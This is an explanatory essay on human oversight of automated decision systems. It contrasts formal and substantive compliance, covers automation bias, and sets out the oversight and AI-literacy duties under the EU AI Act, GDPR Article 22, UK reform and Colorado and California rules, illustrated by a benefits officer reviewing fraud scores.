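# What People Must Understand Before Relying on AI Outputs, and When Compliance Is Only Formal

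## What is the difference between complying on paper and complying in fact?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that a person monitors an AI system, checks what it produces and can step in before its outputs do harm. Laws, professional rules and codes of ethics increasingly require it, and many also require whoever acts on the output to have at least a basic understanding of the system. That means knowing what the system is for, what its output means, how reliable it is in the present use and how it tends to fail. An organisation can meet such rules by arranging for certain steps to take place, but those steps may not protect anyone.

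A benefits officer works through claims on a screen. Each file opens with a fraud score between 0 and 100, which software has computed from tax records and past claims, and a recommendation to keep paying or stop. Nothing happens to the claim until the officer clicks "approve" to accept the recommendation or "reject" to refuse it. She has two minutes per file, which makes 210 files in a seven-hour day without breaks.

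A school cleaner's file reaches an officer with a score of 87 and a recommendation to stop the payment. The software has counted one job as two because the employer changed its registered name mid-year, so the tax records appear to show twice the income on the claim form. A payslip further down in the file would show the mistake to anyone who opened it, but the officer approves the recommendation after ninety seconds.

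Australia's Robodebt scheme came close to having human review only on paper. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes how the scheme compared tax data with the incomes that welfare recipients had reported between 2016 and 2019. Many employees, working under targets that put volume ahead of accuracy, passed on the resulting debt notices without proper review.

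The officer is the *operator*, the person who receives an AI output and decides or acts on it. The company that developed the software and supplies it under its own name is the *provider*. The benefits agency, which uses the software in its work and directs the officer, is the *deployer*. "Provider" and "deployer" follow the EU AI Act, but "operator" does not. In *Article 3* of the Act, as published by the European Commission, "operator" covers providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors, so the agency is an operator and the officer is not. The EDPS does use the word for an individual, but only for one with proper training and enough authority to override the system. Using that definition would assume that the officer has both, which is in doubt.

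### What the officer may lack

The most obvious gap is knowledge of the case. The officer can read a summary and perhaps one document in two minutes. She does not know that the cleaner has only one job, and she could not learn this from instruction about AI. To find out, she needs the payslip and the time to read it.

Knowing the system is different from knowing benefit claims. Suppose that out of every hundred claims that score 87, investigators later confirm fraud in thirty. An officer who knows this will treat the score as a reason to look closer, but one who takes 87 to mean an 87 per cent chance of fraud will treat it as near proof. Twenty years of experience with benefit claims would not tell her which reading is right, or that the software is less reliable when employers change their names. She can learn this only from the provider, which ought to have tested the software, or from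 the deployer, which can compare old scores with what investigations found.

Even if she has read the payslip and knows about the fault, she may lack the authority to disagree. Poland's employment offices used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories. Their advisers had the formal right to override it, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

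How much authority a "reject" button gives an officer depends on what happens after she clicks it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "pseudo-options", which only seem to influence the system, from options that are real but unattractive. If the agency's software restores every rejected recommendation overnight, the officer has a pseudo-option. If each rejection means filling out a form and having an awkward talk with her manager, the option is real but unattractive, and with 200 files to go she may seldom use it.

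Sterz and colleagues group both kinds of knowledge as "epistemic access" and call authority "causal power". It helps in practice to separate the two kinds of knowledge because they need different remedies. Sending the officer on a course about the software, for example, does nothing about the two minutes. Sterz and colleagues also require self-control and intentions that fit the role. An officer with all the knowledge and authority she needs can still let an error through because she is exhausted by the time she reaches file 190, or because she has come to see clearing the queue as her job.

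### Formal and substantive compliance

Suppose a rule requires the agency to have a trained member of staff review every decision to stop a benefit. The agency's log for the cleaner's claim records the officer's name, the date of her training, the time she opened the file and her click. This is *formal compliance*, also called procedural compliance, which means having the steps a rule names, whether or not they achieve its purpose. *Substantive compliance* means achieving that purpose, which here requires a reviewer who can and does stop wrong recommendations. The agency has full formal compliance, but no substantive compliance in the cleaner's case.

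Other writers draw a similar distinction. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for applications built on language models, contrasts "ceremonial" review, a formal sign-off, with review that questions the evidence and reasoning. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer cannot, in practice, judge independently. Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto, writing about EU technology law in Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), ask whether the mere presence of a human implies accountability.

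An inspector reading the log can't distinguish the entry for the cleaner from the entry for a careful review that reached the right answer. Counting rejections wouldn't help much either. On a day when the software makes no mistakes, an attentive officer who approves all 210 files complies in substance if she would have rejected a wrong one, but the log doesn't record whether she would have.

Substantive compliance does not require perfection, since no reviewer catches everything. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and say that how much is enough depends on the setting. An agency can also comply in substance without complying formally. A colleague who knows the software well but never took the training course might catch the double-counted job, even though the agency has broken its rule on paper.

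Procedure can still serve substance, and it is often all an outsider can check. Administrative law, the law that governs public agencies, has long worked this way. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) describes how courts review the process when judging the substance would exceed their competence. A judge who can't redo 210 fraud assessments a day can still check whether the agency gave its officers the whole file and the time to read it.

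Precise rules constrain people who would rather not follow them. If a rule calls for "adequate review," a manager can decide that twenty seconds is adequate, which a ten-minute minimum would prevent. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) draws on legal scholarship to show that exact rules limit how far officials can drift in using their discretion, but also let anyone who can predict how inspectors will judge compliance satisfy the rule without serving its purpose. For example, a reviewer could meet the ten-minute minimum by leaving the file open on the screen without reading it.

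Some procedures address the officer's weaknesses directly. The EDPS describes workflows in which the operator records a judgement before seeing the system's output, or two people assess the same case without knowing each other's answer. In the benefits office, the officer would check the payslips and note whether the cleaner's income matched the claim before seeing the 87. With enough time, this would probably have saved the cleaner's payment. With two minutes per file, the officer would type "no view" into the new box and move on, so the added step would exist only on paper.

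A duty to give reasons can also either help or hinder oversight. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must explain their conduct may pay closer attention, but that an operator who has to file a report after each override may stop overriding. So an agency that requires reasons only for rejecting the AI's output makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. It could remove much of that difference by also asking for reasons for a sample of approvals.

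### Automation bias

Lack of time partly explains the officer's click, but perhaps not entirely. The payslip was in the file and she had thirty seconds left, but she did not look. One likely cause is what psychologists call *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants. It is much older than current AI, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point to a long record of it in aviation. The EU AI Act names it in its duty of human oversight.

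In *Automation*, a report to NASA's Ames Research Center, the psychologist Linda Skitka called the two forms of this bias errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong output without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. The cleaner's case is an example. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine failed to detect it. Suppose that a claim for housing support arrives the same afternoon with a score of 9 and a recommendation to keep paying. The lease in the file is a clumsy forgery, but the software does not read leases. Before the agency bought the software, the officer would have routinely checked the lease. Now she sees the 9 and approves the claim. Errors of omission are probably harder to guard against, because the screen shows no false accusation that she might doubt.

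By this definition, an officer is biased only if she relies on the software "more than its reliability warrants." If it is nearly always right about claimants with one employer and a steady wage, she can reasonably accept those recommendations quickly, and rejecting sound ones out of general suspicion does harm. One bad approval does not prove bias either, because she might have weighed the evidence and made an honest mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier expect bias to be difficult to prove in legal practice, partly because for many decisions it is hard or impossible to establish what the correct, unbiased answer would have been. An officer also cannot judge how much to rely on an 87 unless she has some idea of how often an 87 is wrong.

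### Taking part in a decision and overseeing it

Laux and Ruschemeier see the greatest danger where institutions presuppose a human decision but a machine in fact directs it. The benefits office, where on paper the officer decides every claim, fits that description. Asking what would happen if she did nothing helps show what her click contributes. This is in effect the test Baum and Laux (2026) propose in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*.

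Under the current process, the claim would stay undecided, because every decision requires the officer's approval. Baum and Laux call this role constitutive and compare it to a gate; the common name is "human in the loop". Now suppose the agency redesigns the process so that the software stops payments automatically at midnight. Until then, an officer can review the list and cancel any stop she thinks is wrong. Her role has become corrective, more like a switch than a gate, and the common name is "human on the loop". The only change on the screen may be a button's label, but a payment that once needed a person's approval to be stopped now stops unless a person intervenes. A mandatory sign-off is still constitutive, however routine it has become.

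According to Baum and Laux, a person who must approve a system's decisions is not necessarily overseeing it. They define a human overseer as someone whom the organisation has systematically prepared for the task, and who can consciously monitor the system and intervene when necessary, so as to reduce the risks from the AI substantially. Requiring a click guarantees none of this. It ensures that the click comes before the decision takes effect, but the click may not depend on anything in the file. If an officer approves everything, replacing her with a timer that presses "approve" after ninety seconds would not change which claimants lose which payments.

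The officer also sees too little of the system to oversee it. She handles one file at a time, but the fault with renamed employers affects hundreds of files and can be seen only when somebody compares them or notices how many of these claimants win their appeals. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes the people who carry out a task with an AI system from the people who oversee that work. Oversight in the paper's sense is deliberate, so an organisation has to assign and train people for it rather than rely on whoever happens to be at the screen.

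The power to cancel decisions does not guarantee oversight any more than the power to approve them does. An officer who may cancel any of 4,000 stops before midnight, but looks at none of them, oversees nothing. Her inattention is arguably more dangerous than it would be if each stop needed her approval, because every stop takes effect unless she acts. Baum and Laux accept that the right position is usually necessary for oversight but never sufficient. A careful officer who had to approve each stop, with the payslip and ten minutes, would probably do more for the cleaner than any supervisor with a dashboard. This is compatible with their view, since they claim only that well-run monitoring can protect people better than perfunctory approval, not that monitoring is always better.

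The same person can hold both roles, and sometimes nobody else is available. The agency could tell its officer to clear her files and also to watch for faults in the software. Handling the files makes her familiar with the system but less able to view it critically. The two duties also compete for her time, because the queue grows whenever she stops to investigate a suspicious pattern. Baum and Laux suggest that the deployer add a person at another level who is independent of the daily work. In the benefits agency, this might be an analyst who decides no claims, compares scores with the results of appeals, finds the cluster of renamed employers, and can turn the scoring off until the provider repairs it. Without such a person, the log lists the officer's name beside every wrong decision, including those she could not have prevented. Gaube and colleagues warn of this arrangement, in which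 people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so.

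## What does the EU AI Act ask operators to understand?

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, places duties on the provider and on the agency as deployer, but not on the benefits officer herself. How much she understands depends on how well they carry out those duties. The most detailed duties concern *high-risk systems*, meaning AI systems in uses the Act lists as risky, such as hiring, credit scoring, medical devices and access to public benefits. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

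A high-risk system remains high-risk even if a person approves every decision. In its draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission states that human involvement "has no effect on the classification" (quoted in Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high-risk AI system*, 2026). The agency therefore cannot avoid these duties by showing that an officer approved each decision.

### How the duties reach the operator

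The provider must act first, by supplying *instructions for use* under Article 13. The Act defines these as information for the deployer about, in particular, the system's intended purpose and proper use (the definition appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke). The instructions must also state how accurate the system is, which foreseeable circumstances may make it cause harm, and how people should oversee it. Good instructions for the fraud score would state how often a score of 87 turns out to be fraud and, if the provider knew of the fault, warn about employers that change their names. But Article 13 addresses the instructions to the deployer, so they may never leave the agency's purchasing department.

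Article 14 concerns the design of the system. Its fourth paragraph, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the provider to supply the system so that the people who oversee it are "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do the following:

- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to notice when it goes wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
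- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

This list, together with the intended purpose in the instructions, comes close to a basic understanding of the system. The officer must be able to find out what a score of 87 means and when to distrust it, but she doesn't need to know how the software computes it.

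The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. For example, it could design a screen that shows the payslip before the score, or state in the instructions that an officer needs ten minutes per file. The first paragraph of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* requires deployers to take appropriate measures to use a high-risk system according to its instructions, so the agency could not ignore the ten minutes.

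Article 26(2) requires the agency to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. An agency whose managers forbid overrides would fail the authority requirement, however good its training. Support could well include time, but Article 26 sets no minimum, so an agency might argue that two minutes are enough.

Sometimes one organisation owes all of these duties. According to Data Protection Report, an employer becomes a provider if it builds an AI agent to sift CVs or puts its own brand on another company's high-risk system. If the employer starts from another company's system, its recruiters depend on what that original provider reveals. Article 25, as amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), requires the original provider to tell the new one about known limitations and failure modes.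 This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. An employer that ignores such a condition would still have to explain the system's faults to its recruiters, even though nobody had to disclose those faults to the employer.

### What "enabled" leaves open

A provider can enable someone to understand a system without making sure that she does. Suppose the fraud software has a help button beside each score that clearly explains what an 87 means, but the officer has never pressed it. On a narrow reading of Article 14, the provider has still enabled her to interpret the score and is not responsible for whether she uses the button.

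Laux and Ruschemeier reject that reading. They argue that Article 14 requires effective oversight, so a provider that never checks whether its measures work makes the requirement meaningless. A provider could answer that the article's first paragraph only requires designing the system so that people "can" oversee it effectively, and that "can" describes an opportunity, as "enabled" does. Both readings fit the text, and no court has had to choose between them because Article 14 does not apply yet.

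The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" adds a second uncertainty. It sensibly lets the duty vary, because a recruiter who checks a ranked list of applicants once a week needs a stop button less than a nurse who watches an automatic drug pump. But Article 14 sets no minimum. The provider is the first to judge what is proportionate, and it does so before the sale, when it may not know that the agency will allow two minutes per file.

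Suppose the provider's tools are excellent but the officer still believes that a score of 87 means an 87 per cent chance of fraud. The agency is the most likely to be in breach, because Article 26(2) required it to choose someone with the necessary competence. The provider is probably safe on the narrow reading. On Laux and Ruschemeier's reading, its position would depend on whether other officers make the same mistake. If most do, the provider's explanation does not work, and the provider should have found that out. The officer has not broken the Act, since she is neither a provider nor a deployer.

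The agency has a stronger defence if it trained her properly, confirmed that she could read the scores, and gave her time to do so, because it could then argue that it assigned a competent person who made a mistake. Its defence would be much weaker if it had only a signed attendance sheet, which proves little more than that she attended.

### Two people for biometric identification

Article 14 prescribes a specific procedure for one group of systems, those used for remote biometric identification. These systems identify people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing features such as their faces with a database. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. For example, a football club that compares faces at the gate with a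 list of banned fans would need two trained employees to confirm a match before turning anyone away.

The two-person requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match may do the most damage in these areas, since it can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border. When the police use such systems live in public places, Article 5 still prohibits decisions with an adverse legal effect based solely on the system's output, but it does not require a second person.

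Two confirmations are easy to record but only sometimes useful. If the second employee sees that a colleague has already confirmed the match, she may rely on the colleague as well as the machine.

### Awareness of automation bias, and the problem of proof

Article 14 is, as far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It requires that overseers can remain aware of the bias, but contains no express duty to reduce it. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat this as a duty to notify. For example, the fraud software might display a reminder under every score that people tend to rely too much on automated recommendations, and the officer would probably stop noticing it within a day.

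Their doubt about awareness rests on what causes the bias. Psychologists mostly explain it by where people direct their attention, and they list tiredness, workload, task difficulty, screen design and the operator's accountability for results among the likely factors. An officer who knows about automation bias still has 210 files to clear. A shorter queue might make her rely less on the score, but it would not make her more aware of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier admit that the causes and remedies remain uncertain in high-risk uses of AI, so their argument does not show that warnings are useless. Experiments on whether informed people catch errors are better evidence on that point.

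The division of labour between providers and deployers makes this worse. Laux and Ruschemeier call it "asymmetric" in their published abstract. Article 14 names automation bias in a duty for providers, who control the screen and the instructions, while deployers control the workload, the staffing and much of the training. Article 26, which covers deployers, does not mention the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier propose reading the two articles together, so that a deployer must also act on the causes within its control. They call this interpretation possible and, in their view, plausible, which is a fair assessment.

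The Act names automation bias but not *algorithm aversion*, which is when people distrust an algorithm even though it is more accurate than a person, as they sometimes do. A provider that fears a fine for automation bias might therefore design its system to encourage users to reject its recommendations. Bank staff could then turn down sound recommendations to grant loans, which would harm the applicants.

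Proving a breach would be hard in any case, because awareness is a state of mind and psychologists usually need to observe many decisions to establish a bias. Re-running an office's work as an experiment afterwards would probably be too expensive and slow.

Laux and Ruschemeier borrow a hiring example to show how unclear the correct answer can be. The provider's fairness test requires the selection rate of any minority group to be at least 80 per cent of the rate of the most successful group. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system selects three women and four men for interview. The women's rate is 0.30 and the men's is 0.40, a ratio of 0.75, so the result fails the test. But the difference is only one person, and the recruiter may reasonably judge the selection fair. EU discrimination law would not bind her to the provider's 80 per cent threshold. If she approves the list, nobody can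 easily show whether she deferred to the system or made her own judgement.

The authors therefore expect courts to rely on expert witnesses to examine working conditions. The benefits agency's log might then become evidence against it, since hundreds of approvals at ninety-second intervals suggest that nobody was reading the files. This seems more promising than trying to prove what the officer was thinking about the cleaner's claim. It also fits a duty on deployers better than one on providers, because the agency, as the deployer, set the pace.

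Some systems are exempt from Article 14. Under Article 6(3), a provider may conclude that its system poses no significant risk even though the use is on the list, for instance because the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people can still rely too much on a system meant only to support a decision. The provider assesses the risk itself, before the sale and without prior review by an authority. The 2026 regulation keeps the provider's duty to document the assessment, which national authorities should be able to request.

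Compliance with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act also does not settle whether a decision counts as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

### The missing standard on oversight

Laux and Ruschemeier want technical standards to fill part of this gap by referring to current research on automation bias. *Harmonised standards* are specifications that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal has published the reference to a standard, authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, harmonised standards for human oversight are still in development.

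Germany's standards institute published the English version of a draft standard on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). DIN's table of contents includes clauses on reaction times, overload, training material and the independence of people who check biometric matches. It also lists one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it, which together take up less than a page. Laux and Ruschemeier had expected lawmakers and standards bodies to be reluctant to prescribe tests for every high-risk system. Judging by its heading, the clause on testing goes further than they predicted.

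The draft also has a limited audience. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, which mostly means providers. A benefits agency that wants to know how many files an officer can properly review in a day may not find the answer there. The Commission's guidelines could help, since the amended Article 96 requires them to cover Article 26. But *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines cover only which systems are high-risk, and that guidance on the duties themselves is to follow.

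In October 2025 the standards bodies tried to catch up by adopting an "exceptional and temporary measure" to speed up the work, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A related standard on quality management is further along than the one on oversight. Its formal vote closed in June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

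### When the duties apply

The late standards were one of the EU's main reasons for postponing the high-risk duties, along with late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. The European Union's amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for the Act's listed uses would have begun to apply. It sets these dates:

| What applies | From when |
|---|---|
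| AI literacy (Article 4) | 2 February 2025, with new wording since 27 July 2026 |
| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The last row applies to the benefits officer. If her software was on the market before December 2027 and its design does not change significantly, the agency and the provider have until August 2030 to comply. A bank with an equally old credit-scoring system has no final deadline and must comply only if the design changes significantly. This holds even for copies the bank buys later, because the exemption depends on when the first unit of that type and model reached the market. Providers who update their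 software often will probably lose this exemption soon, but the rule gives others a reason not to change old designs.

The regulation changes where Articles 13, 14 and 26 apply, but not their wording. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where product-safety laws already give equivalent protection, so that some of the Act's requirements, potentially including those in Articles 13 and 14, can be limited for such products. The Commission cannot use this power to limit Article 26. For machinery, the sector's own safety regulation will instead take over the Act's design requirements. Article 26 will not be carried over, so the Act will not oblige a factory to assign a competent overseer to an AI safety component in a press.

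### The looser duty of AI literacy

Until December 2027, then, Article 4 is the agency's only general duty under the Act to see that its staff understand AI. It covers AI systems at every level of risk, so it also applies to the office assistant that drafts letters to claimants. The Act defines *AI literacy* as the skills, knowledge and understanding to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, its risks and the harm it can cause. This is broader and vaguer than understanding one system, so an officer could know a good deal about AI in general and still misread the 87.

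The old Article 4 required providers and deployers to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. Under the new wording, they must take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" but need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. Both versions require them to consider people's training and experience, the context of use and the people the system affects. The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply.

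A November 2025 proposal would have weakened the duty further by replacing the mandatory requirement, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the final text as an "obligation of means rather than a purely voluntary model". Such an obligation requires an organisation to make an effort but not to guarantee a result.

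Lawmakers explained in recital 8 of the European Union's regulation that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular. They have a point. A bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements should not have to work out what level of literacy is "sufficient" for its three employees, and no employer can guarantee what another person has understood. *EU AI Act* (2026), from the German learning platform AI Campus, welcomes the outcome as a pragmatic adjustment that preserves the duty.

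But the argument about small companies does not justify the whole change, because the new wording applies equally to ministries and large banks, which can afford to find out whether their staff understand the systems they use. Elsewhere in the same regulation, lawmakers simplified the paperwork only for smaller companies, and they could have done something similar here. The recital also calls AI literacy a strategic priority for organisations regardless of legal duties and sanctions. That may be true, but a legal duty matters most for organisations that do not consider AI literacy a priority.

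The greater loss is the requirement that literacy be sufficient. If the agency showed its officers a half-hour video and most of them still took 87 for a probability, an inspector could have asked under the old wording whether their literacy was sufficient. Now the agency can reply that the video supported the development of their literacy. The inspector could still object that a general video ignores the officers' working context, but that is a narrower complaint. In practice the difference may be modest, because the old duty required only best efforts, and the European Commission's *AI Literacy Questions and Answers* had already stated that employers did not have to measure what their employees knew.

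After the change, Article 26(2) still requires overseers of high-risk systems to have the competence they need, because the sentence that rules out a guaranteed level of AI literacy refers only to the duty in Article 4. Once Article 26(2) applies, an agency cannot defend an officer's ignorance by pointing out that Article 4 does not guarantee she will learn anything.

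## When does human involvement count under privacy law?

The AI Act's high-risk duties apply whether or not a person approves each decision, but that approval matters much more under data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that affect someone legally or in a similarly significant way, as a decision to stop a benefit does. If an officer takes a real part in the decision, it is no longer based solely on automated processing and falls outside Article 22, according to *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), a press release from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens). The test of whether a person took a real part is usually called *meaningful human involvement*.

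Organisations have good reasons to keep their decisions outside Article 22. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, Article 22 permits solely automated decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law permits them, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must also let people obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. A benefits agency can rarely rely on a contract or consent, so unless a law permits automation, it needs a person to make the decision.

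That gives the agency a reason to hire an officer, but not necessarily to give her enough time. At ten minutes per file, she would review 42 files a day instead of 210. If both arrangements took the agency outside Article 22, the careful one would cost five times as much with no extra legal benefit. The school cleaner would lose her protection against automated decisions because of a cursory review. She would keep her other GDPR rights, such as the right to have wrong data corrected, but she would have to discover the mistake before she could use that right.

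### The European guidelines and the SCHUFA ruling

In guidelines adopted in February 2018, the EU's data protection authorities warned that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The Spanish authority, AEPD, quotes the main passage in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. Under the guidelines, if an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. To count, the oversight must come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

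The benefits officer may have had the authority, but she approved the cleaner's file without opening the payslip, so she did not consider all the relevant data. Under the guidelines' wording, the agency would struggle to show that her approval took this decision outside Article 22.

An organisation that calculates a score can fall under Article 22 even if another organisation makes the final decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to banks. It argued that it made no decisions about anyone, since the banks decided whom to lend to. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case.

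Under the ruling, the bank employee's presence matters less than how far the outcome depends on the score, but the ruling doesn't define "strongly". If a bank's decisions match the score 99 times in 100, its staff may be following the score blindly, or they may be checking each application and finding that the score is usually right. No one can tell which from the rate of agreement alone. The 2018 guidelines matter more than the ruling for a benefits agency that runs the fraud software itself, because no separate company passes it a score.

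### The British reform

In 2025 Parliament replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, treats this wording as confirming the ICO's existing guidance. Under that guidance, a person must be able to exercise real influence over the decision before it takes effect, and must have the "authority, discretion and competence" to alter it.

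The consequences of failing the test have changed more than the test itself. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, describes a move from prohibiting automated decisions, with exceptions, to allowing them with safeguards. An organisation may now fully automate a decision if it informs people, lets them make their case, provides human intervention and allows them to contest the result. Stricter rules remain for sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations now have less reason to pretend that a person reviewed a decision, because in most cases they no longer need one of the three old grounds to automate it, though they still have to pay for the safeguards.

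The ICO also consulted until 29 May 2026 on draft guidance about what involvement requires. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that the draft puts more emphasis than before on the reviewer's capacity. Reviewers must be "suitably trained and qualified to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations, and risks". They must act before the decision applies to anyone, and ad hoc spot checks are not enough. If an officer examined every fiftieth file, she might find faults in the software, but the other 49 decisions would still be solely automated. The draft is not binding, and the final wording may differ.

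### California and Colorado

California's rules on automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027. They apply to businesses above certain thresholds of revenue or data use, and only when technology "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that this means using the output to make a significant decision, such as whom to hire, without human involvement. A person's part counts as human involvement only if that person

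- knows how to interpret and use the output
- reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information
- has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

If any of these is missing, the business must tell people in advance that it uses the technology and give them access to information about how it works. With some exceptions, it must also offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. As under the GDPR, a business can avoid these duties by involving a person, but the California rules expressly require that person to know something about the output.

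Colorado largely denies businesses that option. The governor signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) on 14 May 2026, and the law's duties also begin on 1 January 2027. It covers a tool if the output affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor in a decision about matters such as jobs, loans, housing or public benefits. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) says that human review of each output does not by itself exempt an organisation. The law firm adds that there would be little reason to use a tool whose output had no effect on the decision.

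The question of human involvement arose again when the state had to define a trivial factor. In August the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two definitions for comment. Under the first, an output was trivial only if its impact was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". An employer could prove this by showing, for instance, that the manager had recorded an independent judgement before seeing the score. Under the second, more generous definition, an output could be trivial if other information played a much larger role and the manager had analysed that information independently, understood the subject and had authority to decide. The manager had to understand the subject, such as hiring, but not the AI system, so a manager who had no idea how the tool ranked people could still have helped the employer avoid the law.

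Colorado then moved towards the stricter approach. An interim draft in October presumed that a score had influenced a decision if the manager saw the score and the decision matched it. According to National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026), this presumption applied to an internal promotion tool even if the manager also interviewed every candidate and read their files. The state adopted its rules on 19 November. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) explains that a tool may count as influential if the person responsible for the decision reviews its output, or if the output narrows the information that person considers. The law would probably apply to an employer who ranks several hundred applicants and mainly interviews those at the top.

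In Colorado, human review matters at a later stage, when someone who has been turned down asks for it. The employer must then provide "meaningful human review" as far as is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be trained for the review, have authority to override the decision, consider the available primary evidence and not "default to the system output". The law also requires access to enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

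This comes close to a basic understanding of the system, but the words "commercially reasonable" could allow a company to refuse the review altogether. Under the adopted rules, a company may weigh the cost and the availability of qualified staff against the potential harm. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) notes that a company must support any refusal with specific evidence. That should at least prevent employers from calling every review too expensive without showing why.

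Colorado's law might not help the cleaner, even though it covers public benefits. Its definition of a consequential decision excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology. The benefits agency would probably argue that this exclusion covers the fraud score. The cleaner could reply that the agency used the score to decide whether she remained eligible, a decision the law expressly covers.

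Enforcement may also start late because the AI company xAI has sued to block the law. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has until 17 December, 28 days from the adoption of the rules, to ask the court for an injunction. A court order bars the attorney general from enforcing the law until 14 days after the court rules on that motion. Until 2030, the attorney general must also give companies 60 days to correct any violation that can be corrected, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary of the law, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

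### Which rules require understanding?

Suppose a recruiter has plenty of time, considers the evidence in every application and has the authority to overrule a hiring tool's rankings. The tool gives one candidate a fit score of 87, which measures how closely her answers match qualities the employer chose, such as adaptability. The recruiter mistakenly believes the score means she has an 87 per cent chance of doing well in the job.

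The recruiter's involvement should not count under California's test, because he does not know how to interpret the score. It should not count under the ICO's draft guidance either. The result under Colorado's definition of review is less certain. That definition requires training and *access* to enough information to understand the output, so an employer could argue that the recruiter had access to a clear explanation and misread it. The word "enabled" in Article 14 of the AI Act is ambiguous in the same way.

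Under the 2018 European guidelines, the answer depends on what "competence" means. The Spanish authority uses the word to mean the power or task that allows someone to change the outcome, which makes it almost a synonym for authority. But Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the consultation version of the Dutch guidance, uses it to mean the knowledge and skills to make the decision and a general understanding of how the algorithm reaches its results. The practical difference is small, because the Spanish authority separately requires training that covers the system's capabilities and limitations. Still, a company that read only the European guidelines could conclude that a senior manager with the power to say no is enough.

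| Source of the test | What the person must have or do | Understanding of the system |
|---|---|---|
| European guidelines on GDPR Article 22 | Authority and competence to change the decision; consider all relevant data | Implied at most, through "competence" |
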